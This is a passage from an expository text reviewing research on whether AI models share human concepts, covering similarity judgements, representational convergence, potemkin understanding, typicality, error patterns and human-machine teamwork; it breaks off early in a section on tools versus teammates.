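Two people asked to pick the odd one out of the same three pictures agree only about two-thirds of the time. Someone who guessed would match another person's choice a third of the time. A machine that predicted individual choices correctly 67 per cent of the time would therefore do about as well as anyone could expect.

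In a 2025 paper in Nature Machine Intelligence, Du and colleagues used the task to compare people with two AI systems. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), they analysed 4.7 million judgements about the 1,854 objects from people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, a model that also accepts images. They built a map with 66 dimensions for each of the three. Many of the models' dimensions were easy to name, such as "animal-related" or "fine-grained pattern". The models' maps were strongly aligned with the human one, and with activity in brain areas that respond especially to faces and places.

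The names are weaker evidence than the alignment. The program that builds the maps allows no negative numbers and pushes most of the others towards zero because this makes the dimensions easier for people to interpret, so we would expect the models' dimensions to make sense to us. It is more surprising that they resemble the dimensions behind people's choices, since one of the models had learned mostly from text. But the resemblance is incomplete. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025), concepts extracted from language models predicted people's choices with less than 67.67 per cent accuracy, the most that people's agreement with one another would allow.

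### Fine distinctions and broad ones

An overall score can hide where people and machines differ. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, Nature, 2025) therefore splits the odd-one-out task into three levels. In coarse sets, the three pictures come from broadly different categories; in fine sets, they all come from the same category; and in boundary sets, two come from one category and the third from another. The table gives the percentage of sets on which vision models chose the same picture as most people, before and after extra training, and how well people agreed with one another.

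| Level | Models before | Models after | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36.1–57.4 | 65.7–68.6 | 61.9 |
| Fine | 46.0–62.9 | 58.9–62.9 | 65.9 |
| Boundary | 70.4–93.7 | up to 93.2 | 89.2 |

Before the extra training, most of the models could tell which picture came from a different category, but they were poor at comparing broad categories. The weakest model scored 36 per cent on these broad comparisons, hardly better than guessing. It placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because they had similar textures, colours or backgrounds, while people put lizards with other animals. Two general-purpose models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better vision models.

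For the extra training, Muttenthaler and colleagues first adjusted one model until it predicted people's odd-one-out choices well. They used this model as a teacher to label a much larger collection of pictures as people probably would, then trained the other models on those labels. Afterwards the models scored higher on the coarse sets than people did. This was possible because the right answer was whatever most people chose, and individual people often disagree with the majority.

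The trained models also tended to be more uncertain about the questions that people took longer to answer. For coarse sets, the correlation between the two was about 0.5, up from little or none before training. The training helped with other tasks too, such as learning a new category from a single picture, where results improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. So people's broad categories seem to be useful, and the models learned more than how to imitate people's answers.

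Muttenthaler and colleagues trained their machines on people's judgements, which may be the only reason the machines resemble us. Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*, tried to get the resemblance without such training. They gave a network thousands of short tasks, each with a hidden rule such as "small animals" or "fabric items", which it had to work out from a few pictures. The resulting representations predicted people's odd-one-out choices better than the network's original ones did. They also better predicted activity in the parts of the brain that recognise objects, faces and scenes, though only three people were scanned. A network that learned the same tasks without having to work out each rule afresh usually improved less.

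This suggests that people's representations are organised as they are partly because people constantly have to learn new distinctions. But the human categories may instead have come from the rules, which Demircan and colleagues took from features inside CLIP, a model that had learned from captions people wrote.

### What makes a language model's map more like ours

Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, compared 77 models that anyone can download. They chose 128 objects, such as a lion, a banjo and a car, and asked each model 35,000 questions about which of two objects was more like a third. They built a map from each model's answers and rotated, resized and shifted it to fit the human map as closely as possible. Each model's score was the share of the variation in the human map that its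 fitted map accounted for.

The best predictor of a high score was instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. Models that use longer lists of numbers internally also scored higher. Larger models did better on average, but size didn't predict scores once the researchers controlled for the other differences. Training on images didn't help and was associated with slightly lower scores, other things being equal, though the study included few such models. The results for 213 emotion words were broadly similar.

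The importance of instruction tuning fits the idea that post-training changes more than the style of a model's answers. Studdiford and colleagues conclude that it brings the model's representations closer to people's. But they built the maps from the models' answers, and a model that hasn't learned to follow requests may answer badly about things it represents well. They also found that models that followed instructions well tended to score highly. Comparing the models' internal numbers before and after tuning would help to show whether tuning changes the representations or only the answers.

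Two other results suggest that the score should not be treated as a measure of understanding. GPT-5.4 scored lower than some downloadable models that do much worse on standard tests of reasoning and knowledge. FastText, a much smaller program that gives each word a fixed list of numbers, scored notably high. FastText can't answer questions or draw inferences, so a system can place objects much as people do without most of what we normally expect of someone who has a concept.

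### Speakers, listeners and ten kinds of meaning

Another way to compare people and machines is to study what happens when one person understands another. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (Hong, Shao and Feng, 2026), a speaker told eight stories in Mandarin while a scanner recorded the magnetic fields from the speaker's brain. Twenty-two people then listened to the recordings, about an hour in total, in the same kind of scanner. When people follow a story, their brain activity partly tracks the speaker's, and Hong and colleagues wanted to know which aspects of meaning this depends on.

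They took 766 nouns and verbs from the stories and had 20 other people rate each word on ten dimensions, including movement, time, emotion, cause and how social it is. Five language models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rated the same words. The researchers then tested how well each set of ratings explained the match between speaker and listener, beyond what the sound of the speech could explain.

Overall, the models' ratings explained the match about as well as people's did, and the larger models came closer to people. The pattern also predicted how well each listener had understood the stories. But the models differed from people on some dimensions, most of all on whether a word concerns living things, emotion or social life. Similarly, Studdiford and colleagues found that their models matched people better on furniture and containers than on animals and food.

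These gaps are where we would expect them if some of people's conceptions come from living among other people. They are not very good evidence about the models' internal states, because Hong and colleagues asked the models to rate words out of context. They also used a single speaker, and models have improved since GPT-4.1. Still, the study shows why an overall score isn't enough, since two sets of ratings can predict brain activity about equally well but differ on which things are alive.

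### The deer, the dog and the canoe

People's judgements of similarity change with the situation, but all these comparisons treat them as fixed. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dog, a canoe and a cart pulled by a horse. A model that ignored context chose the dog as the odd one out, since the other two are vehicles. When people saw the same pictures alongside one of a deer, they chose the canoe, because the deer drew their attention to the animals.

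A simplified calculation shows how a machine can do this. Each picture gets one number for "animal" and one for "vehicle", so the dog is (1, 0), the canoe (0, 1) and the cart (1, 1). The similarity of two pictures is the product of their animal numbers plus the product of their vehicle numbers. The cart is then equally similar to the dog and the canoe, scoring 1 with each. If the deer doubles the weight of "animal" and halves that of "vehicle", the cart scores 2 with the dog and 0.5 with the canoe, so the canoe becomes the odd one out.

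Born and colleagues trained a small network to choose such weights from the context picture. This improved their predictions of people's choices by up to 15 per cent over a model that ignored context, and it helped even with models that Muttenthaler and colleagues had already trained to be more like people. A doctor likewise groups rashes one way when deciding what to prescribe and another way when deciding whom to isolate, so a machine that matched her average judgement might get both groupings wrong.

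### Whether capable systems converge

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that as neural networks become more capable, they converge on the same description of the world, whether they learn from pictures, text or something else. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's theory that the things we perceive are imperfect copies of ideal forms. They reasoned that photographs and captions are both traces of the same world, so a system that predicts either of them well enough has to capture the world that produced both. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends this to people by treating brain activity as another trace of that world. If the hypothesis is right, machines will come to organise things as people do, even if nobody designs them to.

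Huh and colleagues tested the idea with 1,024 pictures and their captions from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that a vision model placed nearest to it and the ten captions that a language model placed nearest to its caption. They then counted how many of those captions belonged to the ten pictures. More capable language models had more overlap with the vision models.

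In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with far more pictures. A vision model and a language model shared 13.5 per cent of their ten nearest neighbours when there were 1,024 pictures, but only 0.8 per cent when there were 15 million. In a small collection, both models may pick the same car because there are few cars to choose from. In a large one, they rarely agree even when both choose sensibly, because the vision model can find a car photographed from the same angle while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car.

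Two vision models, or two language models, still agreed on roughly 35 to 62 per cent of neighbours in the larger collections. This is evidence against one possible defence of the hypothesis, that any two systems would agree less when there are more neighbours to choose from. Agreement between vision and language models held steady when Koepke and colleagues always counted the nearest hundredth of the pictures, so that the neighbourhood grew with the collection. So the two kinds of model agree about broad categories but arrange the things within them differently. Longer captions increased agreement until it levelled off at between 100 and 250 words. Recent language models did not continue the trend when the researchers measured capability by tests of reasoning and knowledge.

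Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, also found that bigger networks can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. Some measures of similarity rise with the length of a network's lists of numbers, even when two networks have nothing in common. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 chances of a lucky match, and two with 48 give 2,304. Gröger and colleagues corrected for these effects by shuffling the pairs, so that each picture went with the wrong caption, and measuring how high the score rose by chance. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in the overall layout disappeared, but the networks still agreed about which things were neighbours. Koepke and colleagues point out that these neighbourhoods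 were large enough to count as broad categories, so the two papers largely agree.

Some similarity between networks may come from the way engineers build them. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random starting numbers scored 0.864 on one measure of similarity to each other, while trained models scored 0.612. The untrained models hadn't learned anything from data, so their similarity must come from their shared design. This makes a high score between two language models hard to interpret, though it doesn't explain why some trained networks organise things in the way people do.

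Other results are more favourable. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that vision and language models converge on subtle distinctions that also fit human judgements. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions from networks with different designs and training. The dimensions shared by many networks were also the most similar to those in the human brain. Fewer than ten of these shared dimensions were enough to preserve most of a network's similarity to the brain, as one would expect if networks and brains agree mainly on broad features.

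The best evidence for convergence comes from an experiment that changed what a model did. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) identifies, for each word, the direction in a model's internal numbers that most increases its tendency to produce that word. A single rotation, calculated from some of the words, approximately aligned these directions in a language model with those in a vision model. When the researchers took a word's direction from a text-only model, rotated it and added it to part of an image inside a model that handles both images and text, the second model named a different object there. This is better evidence than a correlation because the direction had roughly the same effect in both models. But the second model had also learned from human language, so the two models didn't develop these similarities independently.

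Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, distinguish a weak claim, that models develop similar patterns of computation, from the strong claim that their internal representations approach a single form. They find the strong claim less well supported, which seems right. A vision model, a language model and a doctor may all group eczema with other skin complaints, far from broken bones, but differ on which rashes are most alike, and a diagnosis often depends on that.

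### A good fit to the wrong model

Researchers often adjust a machine's representations before comparing them with people's. They have good reason to, since a machine might contain the right information but give it the wrong importance. Suppose a machine describes things with two numbers, the first for colour and the second for kind. It places a brown dog at (10, 0), a grey wolf at (0, 0) and a grey car at (0, 2). The wolf is then closer to the car, at a distance of 2, than to the dog, at a distance of 10. If we multiply the colour number by 0.1 and the kind number by 4, the dog moves to (1, 0) and the car to (0, 8). The wolf is now 1 from the dog and 8 from the car, and the dog is about 8.1 from the car. These distances are almost exactly what people gave in the first example. The machine already contained the information that dogs and wolves are of a kind, but our adjustment made this matter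 more than colour.

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested whether such adjustments can make the wrong machine look the most human. They fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million human odd-one-out choices, then had each model generate artificial choices with about as much variation as people show. They refitted all 20 models to each model's choices and checked whether the one that had produced them matched them best. Even with millions of choices, it did so less than 80 per cent of the time, and the mistakes consistently favoured certain models.

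The method does better than guessing, which would be right only 5 per cent of the time. But if the true source of the choices can lose to another candidate, the model that best predicts people's choices may not be the one that works most like a person. The problem doesn't affect every study equally. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that models were poor at broad comparisons before they were fitted to human choices, and Studdiford and colleagues only rotated, resized and shifted their maps, which keeps the distances in proportion.

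### Concepts without a word

The comparisons so far have started from things that people have words or pictures for, but a machine may also have concepts that we lack. Hewitt and colleagues argued in 2025 that our existing vocabulary isn't enough for understanding AI systems, and that we should coin new words for the machines' concepts and for concepts we want to teach them. A medical model might, for example, group patients by a pattern that no doctor has noticed. A test of 128 familiar objects wouldn't reveal that pattern, even if the model scored perfectly.

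In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) propose a way to detect a missing concept. They imagine someone who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by the distances to the North and South Poles. On the surface, getting closer to one pole means getting further from the other. But if the traveller could go straight down, both distances, measured around the globe at that depth, would shrink. Halfway to the centre, each would be half what it was. Someone without the concept DEPTH couldn't make sense of this.

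The test checks for relations whose signs contradict each other. In this example, the two distances normally change in opposite directions, so their relation is negative. Each also has a negative relation to depth. But if both distances shrink as depth grows, they should shrink together, which would make their relation positive. Parisini and colleagues call this contradiction frustration, a term from physics.

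A medical program could have the same problem. Suppose its designers give it the concepts REDNESS and SEVERITY and expect redder rashes to be more severe. If doctors notice rashes late on dark skin, those rashes will look less red but be more severe when recorded. Adding the concept SKIN TONE would explain why the records conflict with the designers' expectation.

In simulations, Parisini and colleagues could distinguish a round Earth from a flat one by this test, but only when they gave more weight to the directions that mattered for the machine's task. An ordinary comparison of angles and lengths did not show the difference. They report that in real language and vision tasks, adding the missing concept reorganised the ones already there. However, their method finds concepts that are missing from the list someone gave the machine, and people may well have words for them, as they do for depth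 and skin tone. To show that a concept is new to us, researchers would have to find a pattern that people can't describe and then show that the machine uses it.

### What a high score would prove

Suppose a medical chatbot's map of skin complaints matched doctors' maps almost perfectly, without any fitting and in every context that anyone tried. Functionalists, who think a concept is whatever plays the right role in thought, would have the most reason to be impressed, because similarity affects which inferences people carry over from one thing to another. If hives and nettle stings are close together on the map, what helps one may help the other. But the chatbot might put meningitis rashes in the right place and still fail to tell anyone to call an ambulance. *Convergence Without Understanding* reports that language models agreed in their representations but disagreed in their reasoning.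 A low score wouldn't settle whether the chatbot shares doctors' concepts either, since Koepke and colleagues mention studies in which networks behaved alike despite differences inside. For a functionalist, a high score is therefore a good reason to test the inferences.

Anyone who thinks a concept needs contact with its object would learn less from the score, because a map shows only relations. They would learn more if they knew what had produced the match. If the chatbot's map had come to resemble the doctors' because training changed it whenever the chatbot misdiagnosed a patient, that would be some evidence that the map tracked the complaints themselves. But a chatbot could get the same score by copying the doctors' similarity ratings.

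For a social externalist, the chatbot could share the doctors' concepts even if it scored very poorly. On Putnam's map, for example, elms and beeches would have been in almost the same place, but he could still think about beeches. The externalist would use the score to predict where two speakers who mean the same thing are likely to mislead each other.

Wittgenstein's followers could accept a high score as a sign of the agreement that a shared practice needs, but they would add that picking the odd one out is a peculiar practice. Nobody in these experiments had to explain or correct a choice, and a bad choice had no consequences. By contrast, a doctor who decides that two rashes are alike may give the second patient the first patient's medicine, and she will find out if the rash gets worse.

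## Whether machines apply concepts in the way people do

Two doctors who agree about which rashes are alike may still disagree about whether a particular patch of skin is a rash. Having a concept also means combining it with other concepts and deciding what falls under it. A machine might use concepts as well as people do but in a different way, making mistakes that no person would make.

### Blue fruit and green bugs

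In 1982 the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a minimum standard for having concepts, the generality constraint. A thinker who can think "a is F" and "b is G" must also be able to think "a is G" and "b is F". For example, an animal that can think that this fruit is green and this bug is blue must also be able to think that this fruit is blue and this bug is green. A doctor with ten concepts of body parts and ten of symptoms could therefore think 100 thoughts by combining them. By this standard, a system that had to learn all 100 separately would have a list of reactions rather than concepts.

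In 2009 the philosopher Elisabeth Camp distinguished a weaker and a stronger way of meeting this standard. An animal meets it in the weaker way if seeing a blue fruit *would* make it think that the fruit is blue, even if it can't think this at any other time or do anything with the thought. Suppose it knows that blue food makes it ill but eats the fruit anyway. It has all the information it needs but can't put it together, so it is doubtful that its thinking is really general. A thinker meets the standard in the stronger way if it can combine concepts in new ways largely independently of what is in front of it, as a doctor does when she wonders whether a patient who has mentioned only a rash has also had a fever.

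Butlin expected medical chatbots to meet even the stronger standard, because they would have to guess at a diagnosis. Current chatbots ask questions that test such guesses, but a model could have learned which question doctors usually ask about a rash. Unusual combinations of symptoms are therefore a better test.

Camp's standard concerns the range of thoughts a system can have. It doesn't require the system to build them from separate stored parts, as a sentence is built from words, so neural networks can meet it in principle. But a system could combine its concepts freely and still apply the concept RASH to every bruise, so meeting the standard doesn't show that it uses concepts as we do.

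### Shea on concepts and imagination

Nicholas Shea thinks that concepts also connect general reasoning with special-purpose systems, such as those for imagery, movement and navigation. Suppose a doctor sees a rash on both of a hiker's shoulders. She can picture a rucksack, notice that its straps would sit where the rash is, and use this in her reasoning, even if nobody has told her where rucksacks rub. Shea calls this ability "plug-and-play". He thinks that people combine the results into one representation of a situation, in what he calls a "global playground". This helps them with the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which of the many things they know are relevant to a question.

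The philosopher Sarah Fisher pointed out that language models lack many of the systems people use when they think with concepts. They don't seem to have a map of space or representations of bodily movement, and it is unclear whether they represent anything as good or bad. Shea, in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, agrees that current models can't run the simulations that people run. He doesn't conclude that they have no concepts, because he regards "concept" as a theoretical term that researchers can define in several ways. If having concepts only requires combining representations freely, then young children, some computer systems and perhaps some animals have them. If the term covers everything people do with concepts, far fewer systems qualify. Shea thinks there is a deep difference between people and current chatbots under either definition.

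Shea is less certain about where the difference lies. A model that has learned from text how colours are arranged may already have something like a special-purpose system for colour. Developers can also add video or connect a model to a robot. But Shea thinks it may be critical to integrate the separate systems, and he leaves open whether that will happen soon or is far beyond current machines. His approach sensibly avoids an argument about the word "concept". It also means that deciding whether to call something a concept doesn't settle how a machine will use it.

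### Defining a concept and then using it

We trust an exam with only a few questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this idea. It treats an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels each possible example or definition as valid (1) or invalid (0). Only one interpretation, *f*\*, is correct. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions that nobody can answer correctly without having *f*\*, given the ways people actually misunderstand the concept.

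Suppose people misunderstand RASH in only two ways, by thinking that rashes must be red or that they must itch. One question about a brown rash and one about a rash that doesn't itch would then be a keystone, because any person who answered both correctly would understand the concept. But a machine might have a third misunderstanding, such as not counting rashes on the palms of the hands. It would answer both questions correctly and still miss some rashes. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages of Russian legend. Like Wittgenstein's pupil, who adds 2 correctly up to 1,000, the machine gives the right answers until someone asks about a case it misunderstands.

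They tested seven models for such cases: Llama 3.3, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL. They used 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as the haiku and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. The table gives the models' error rates when using a concept they had defined correctly.

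| Task | Average error | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether an example fits the concept | 28% | 24% (DeepSeek-R1) | 33% (Qwen2-VL) |
| Produce an example to order | 40% | 23% (Claude 3.5) | 62% (Qwen2-VL) |
| Edit an example so that it fits, or no longer fits | 40% | 29% (Claude 3.5) | 52% (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL) |

Mancoridis and colleagues give the first average as 0.55 because they doubled the error rates for that task so that 1 would correspond to guessing. The table uses the rates before doubling. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, halves the figures for all three tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues scaled only the first, so the post makes the models look better than they were on the other two.

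In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a line for such a poem that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't. Mancoridis and colleagues say that no human would give this pattern of answers. The LessWrong post objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study has no human baseline. The missing baseline is a serious gap because some of the tasks were hard. For psychological biases, for example, the models had to judge posts from an online forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that someone who understood the concept wouldn't make, but these don't show how often people make other mistakes on the same tasks.

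The philosopher Diego Marconi divided knowledge of a word into inferential competence, roughly the ability to connect it with other words, and referential competence, roughly the ability to apply it to things. *Avoiding Conflict* reports that some brain conditions damage one and leave the other intact. The parallel with the models is loose, since they did everything in text, but it suggests that people can have one half of a concept without the other, though this may be unusual.

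The best reply to the objection about memorised definitions is a further analysis by Mancoridis and colleagues, in which a model passed only if it both defined a concept and classified several examples correctly. Models that met the added requirement were only slightly more likely to get ten further examples right. A teacher would normally expect much better from a student who had passed both parts.

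Another test checked whether the models misunderstood concepts consistently. Each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate conversation whether it fitted the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32 per cent of cases and Claude 3.5 in about 30 per cent. The smaller reasoning model o3-mini, which works through a problem before answering, did so in fewer than 2 per cent. Frequent self-contradiction is therefore not a fixed feature of language models, even among those of about the same age.

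But self-consistency didn't guarantee success on another test. Mancoridis and colleagues took general-knowledge questions that a model had answered correctly, had it write and answer related questions, and then asked it to grade its answers. One Claude model correctly said that people who share great-grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers and correctly answered that they were third cousins, but graded that answer as wrong. Across the models, about 31 per cent of such grades were wrong, and o3-mini, with 33 per cent, did no better than average.

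These tests show that, for models from 2024 and early 2025, correctly defining a concept was poor evidence of being able to use it. No one seems to have repeated the tests with 2026 models, so it is unclear how often current models fail in this way. The results are still a reason to test application separately from definition.

### Why a penguin is a less typical bird

Most people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, looked for such differences in typicality inside more than 40 language models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen and the older BERT. They used 1,049 items in 34 categories from 1970s experiments in which people had rated how well each item fitted its category.

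A program sorted each model's internal numbers for the items into groups. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means a perfect match with people's categories, the models scored about 0.55 at whichever stage of processing gave the best match. A version of BERT with 340 million adjustable numbers scored 0.60, as good as or better than models a hundred times its size. Shani and colleagues then tested whether typical items were closer to the category name than less typical ones, such as whether "robin" was closer to "bird" than "penguin" was. The correlation with people's ratings of typicality was below 0.2 for most models and 0.38 for BERT. The models' groups roughly matched people's categories, but closeness to the category name only weakly reflected which items people find typical.

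Shani and colleagues explain this by a trade-off between simplicity and detail. They score a set of groups by adding two quantities. The first is the information that the grouping carries about individual items,

log₂ *N* − (1/*N*) Σ *n* log₂ *n*,

where *N* is the number of items and *n* the number in each group. Eight animals in two groups of four give 3 − 2 = 1 bit, while four groups of two give 3 − 1 = 2 bits. The second quantity is the average squared distance between the items and the centre of their group. Having more groups increases the first quantity but usually reduces the second, because the members of small groups are more alike.

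Lower totals are better, and the models' groups always scored lower than people's categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress information efficiently, while people keep details that make their thinking flexible. Much of this contrast may come from the method. People's ratings don't give the items positions in space, so the distances presumably come from the models' own numbers. The program that formed the models' groups also works by making these same distances small, so its groups should score better on that measure than almost any others, including sensible human ones.

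The finding about typicality doesn't have this problem, but it concerns a model's internal numbers for words, not what the model does with them. A chatbot might say that a penguin is an odd sort of bird even if its internal numbers for "penguin" and "robin" are equally close to those for "bird". Shani and colleagues needed access to these numbers, so they couldn't test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude. They found that many downloadable models don't store typicality in the most obvious place, but how well those models can judge it remains an open question.

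### Whether machines make the same mistakes

A person and a machine can get the same score on a test while getting different questions wrong, so comparing their mistakes can help show whether they apply concepts in the same way. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) compares the mistakes people and vision models made on pictures that earlier researchers had blurred, faded or otherwise distorted. Each person and model had to choose one of 16 categories for what was in the picture.

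One of their measures, error consistency, shows whether two viewers fail on the same pictures more often than they would by chance. Suppose a person and a machine each get 80 out of 100 right. If their mistakes were unrelated, we would expect both to be right on 64 pictures and both wrong on 4, so their results would match on 68. If they actually match on 90, their error consistency is (90 − 68)/(100 − 68), or about 0.69. A score of 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures. A second measure shows whether two viewers who are both wrong give the same wrong answer.

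Xu and colleagues grouped the distortions by how much they reduced people's accuracy, since a slight blur may make a picture harder to recognize than a large loss of contrast does. They left out the hardest group when ranking the models, because people were only guessing. People tended to misidentify the same moderately distorted pictures, often giving the same wrong answer. Some models' wrong guesses resembled people's almost as closely as people's resembled one another's. On harder pictures, people's mistakes differed more from person to person.

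Models trained on both pictures and text, such as CLIP and BLIP, matched people best across both levels of difficulty. Among models trained only on pictures, older convolutional networks, which analyze an image starting from small patches, matched people better on the easier distortions. Vision transformers, which can relate distant parts of an image from the start, matched people better on the harder ones. Vision transformers were often more accurate than the older networks on clear pictures, so accuracy was a poor predictor of whether a model would make errors similar to people's.

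Overall, no model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other. This is fairly good evidence that these models see differently from people, since both comparisons used the same pictures and measures. But only four people saw each kind of distortion at each strength. None of the models was a chatbot, so the study doesn't show whether the large assistants of 2026, which also accept images, make mistakes more like people's.

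### How much people differ from one another

People don't all use a concept in the same way. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Marti, Wu and colleagues asked 1,799 Americans questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Half judged animals and half judged politicians. Each person answered 36 questions about one animal or politician, all of them twice.

When asked the same question twice, people gave the same answer in 88 per cent of cases, so they weren't guessing. A program then grouped people with similar patterns of answers. It kept the number of groups small, adding more only if this explained the answers better, and allowed for inconsistency in each person's answers. It found between 5 and 13 groups for each animal and between 9 and 19 for each politician.

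Marti and colleagues also estimated how many variants their sample had missed, using a method ecologists use to count species. If a survey finds many species only once, there are probably others it hasn't found at all. In the basic version, the number missed is about *a*²/2*b*, where *a* is the number of groups with one member and *b* is the number with two. If 100 people fall into ten groups, of which four have one member and two have two, the estimate adds 16/4 = 4, for a total of 14 variants. Using a refined version, they concluded that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants.

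The paper calls these variants different concepts, but most are better described as different conceptions. Someone who finds a penguin more like a chicken and someone who finds it more like a whale are both thinking about penguins. The chance that two random people belonged to the same group ranged from about 14 to 70 per cent for animals and from 13 to 33 per cent for politicians. In a second experiment, 1,000 people said whether particular adjectives applied to the same animals and politicians, and the number of groups was similar to that in the first. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers. They disagreed about whether seals are graceful, though some of that disagreement may have been about what counts as graceful.

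Marti and colleagues also report that people agreed with each other only 50 per cent of the time on average. That figure is hard to interpret. When a large group chooses between two options, random pairs agree about half the time if opinion splits evenly, and more often if it doesn't. But the figures for individual words went as low as 33 per cent, so they can't be simple rates of matching answers. The groups are better evidence of how much people vary.

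People were also largely unaware of this variation. After each answer, participants guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them. They usually guessed about two-thirds, even for answers that almost nobody else gave. Their guesses rose only when agreement was very high. Someone who assumes that a chatbot means the same thing by a word as she does may therefore be making a mistake she also makes with other people.

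### Inside the human range or outside it

People vary in how they apply concepts, so a program that answers differently from the average person may be doing no more than most people do. To show that the program differs from people in kind, researchers have to show that its answers would be strange coming from anyone.

*CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison, covering 258 experiments from 100 published papers. It gave 50 language models, released between April 2024 and April 2026, the same instructions and questions as the human participants. The experiments concern common sense more generally, including how people learn concepts, assign blame and predict how objects will move. The score, *R*², is the squared correlation between the model's average answers and people's. For each kind of material, the table compares the best model's score with the score between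 two halves of the human participants.

| Material | Best model | One half of the people against the other |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

Larger models generally fitted people better, but they improved much more slowly on this measure than on tests of mathematics and coding. Wu and colleagues checked whether the models differed from people because the models were more often right. In the 11 experiments that reported accuracy, people got 79 per cent right and Gemini 3.1 Pro 73 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Wu and colleagues also repeated 15 experiments with 521 new participants. The new human averages fitted the original ones with a mean *R*² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini's answers.

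Gemini 3.1 Pro was least like people in reasoning about physical events. On Shea's account, we would expect this if people solve such problems partly by imagining what will happen. But the experiments on physical events also used more complicated scenes, so the model may just have failed to recognize what was happening in them.

In these results, models differ from the human average, but they may still fall within the human range, because averages over many people agree far more closely than individuals do. Suppose any two people's ratings have a correlation of 0.3. The averages of two groups of 60 people would then fit each other with an *R*² of about 0.93, but a single person would fit a group's average with an *R*² of only about 0.29. A model that scored 0.59 would therefore be closer to the average than most people are. The numbers are invented, and real agreement varies between experiments,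 but a fair test of whether a model falls within the human range has to compare individual people with the group average in the same way as the model.

Xu and colleagues did compare individuals, which makes their evidence of a difference more direct, though only for vision models. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?*, a January 2026 talk, makes the general claim that current models succeed and fail in ways unlike any naturally intelligent system. It recommends the methods used to study infants, animals and people with brain injuries, who also can't always explain what they understand. The published abstract includes no model names or results, so the claim is a hypothesis. It will also be hard to confirm, because including people with brain injuries makes the range of human successes and failures much wider.

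A better test would look at the pattern of a machine's mistakes. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will get every haiku wrong in the same way. We can work out the misunderstanding from a few poems and predict the mistakes in others. A medical program that misses rashes on dark skin makes a dangerous mistake, but many doctors have made it too. A program that missed rashes only on left elbows would be right more often, but its mistakes would be much less like those people make.

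Researchers could show 100 doctors and a program the same pictures of skin twice, in a different order each time. They would first measure how closely each doctor's mistakes matched those of the other 99, and check whether the program's mistakes matched the doctors' to a similar degree. They would then check whether the program repeated its answers as reliably as the doctors did. Finally, they would look for a misunderstanding that explained the mistakes of each doctor and of the program, and use it to predict their answers to new pictures. If the predictions worked for the doctors but failed for the program, that would be good evidence of a difference in kind. A low error rate wouldn't remove the difference, because a program could make fewer mistakes than any doctor and still make ones that no doctor would expect.

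## What human-machine teams need to have in common

A nurse who works with a doctor for years learns what he tends to miss and checks for it. She will find this harder with a program that makes mistakes no doctor would make. To look after patients with the program, she needs to know what it will do with the word "rash". Designers of human-machine teams disagree about how much more a team has to share. They also disagree about whether a machine can be a team member at all, which is the question of parity of standing.

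### Tools and teammates

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman thinks designers should treat even very capable machines as tools. He wants "supertools" that people can predict and control, so that they can take responsibility for the results. The researcher Advait Sarkar points out that nobody talks about a surgeon collaborating with a scalpel. Unlike a scalpel, though, some machines can propose a different course of action. McCarthy (2024), in *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities*, reports that only a minority in the field hold the tool view, and that critics complain about its simple examples, such as digital cameras and satellite navigation.

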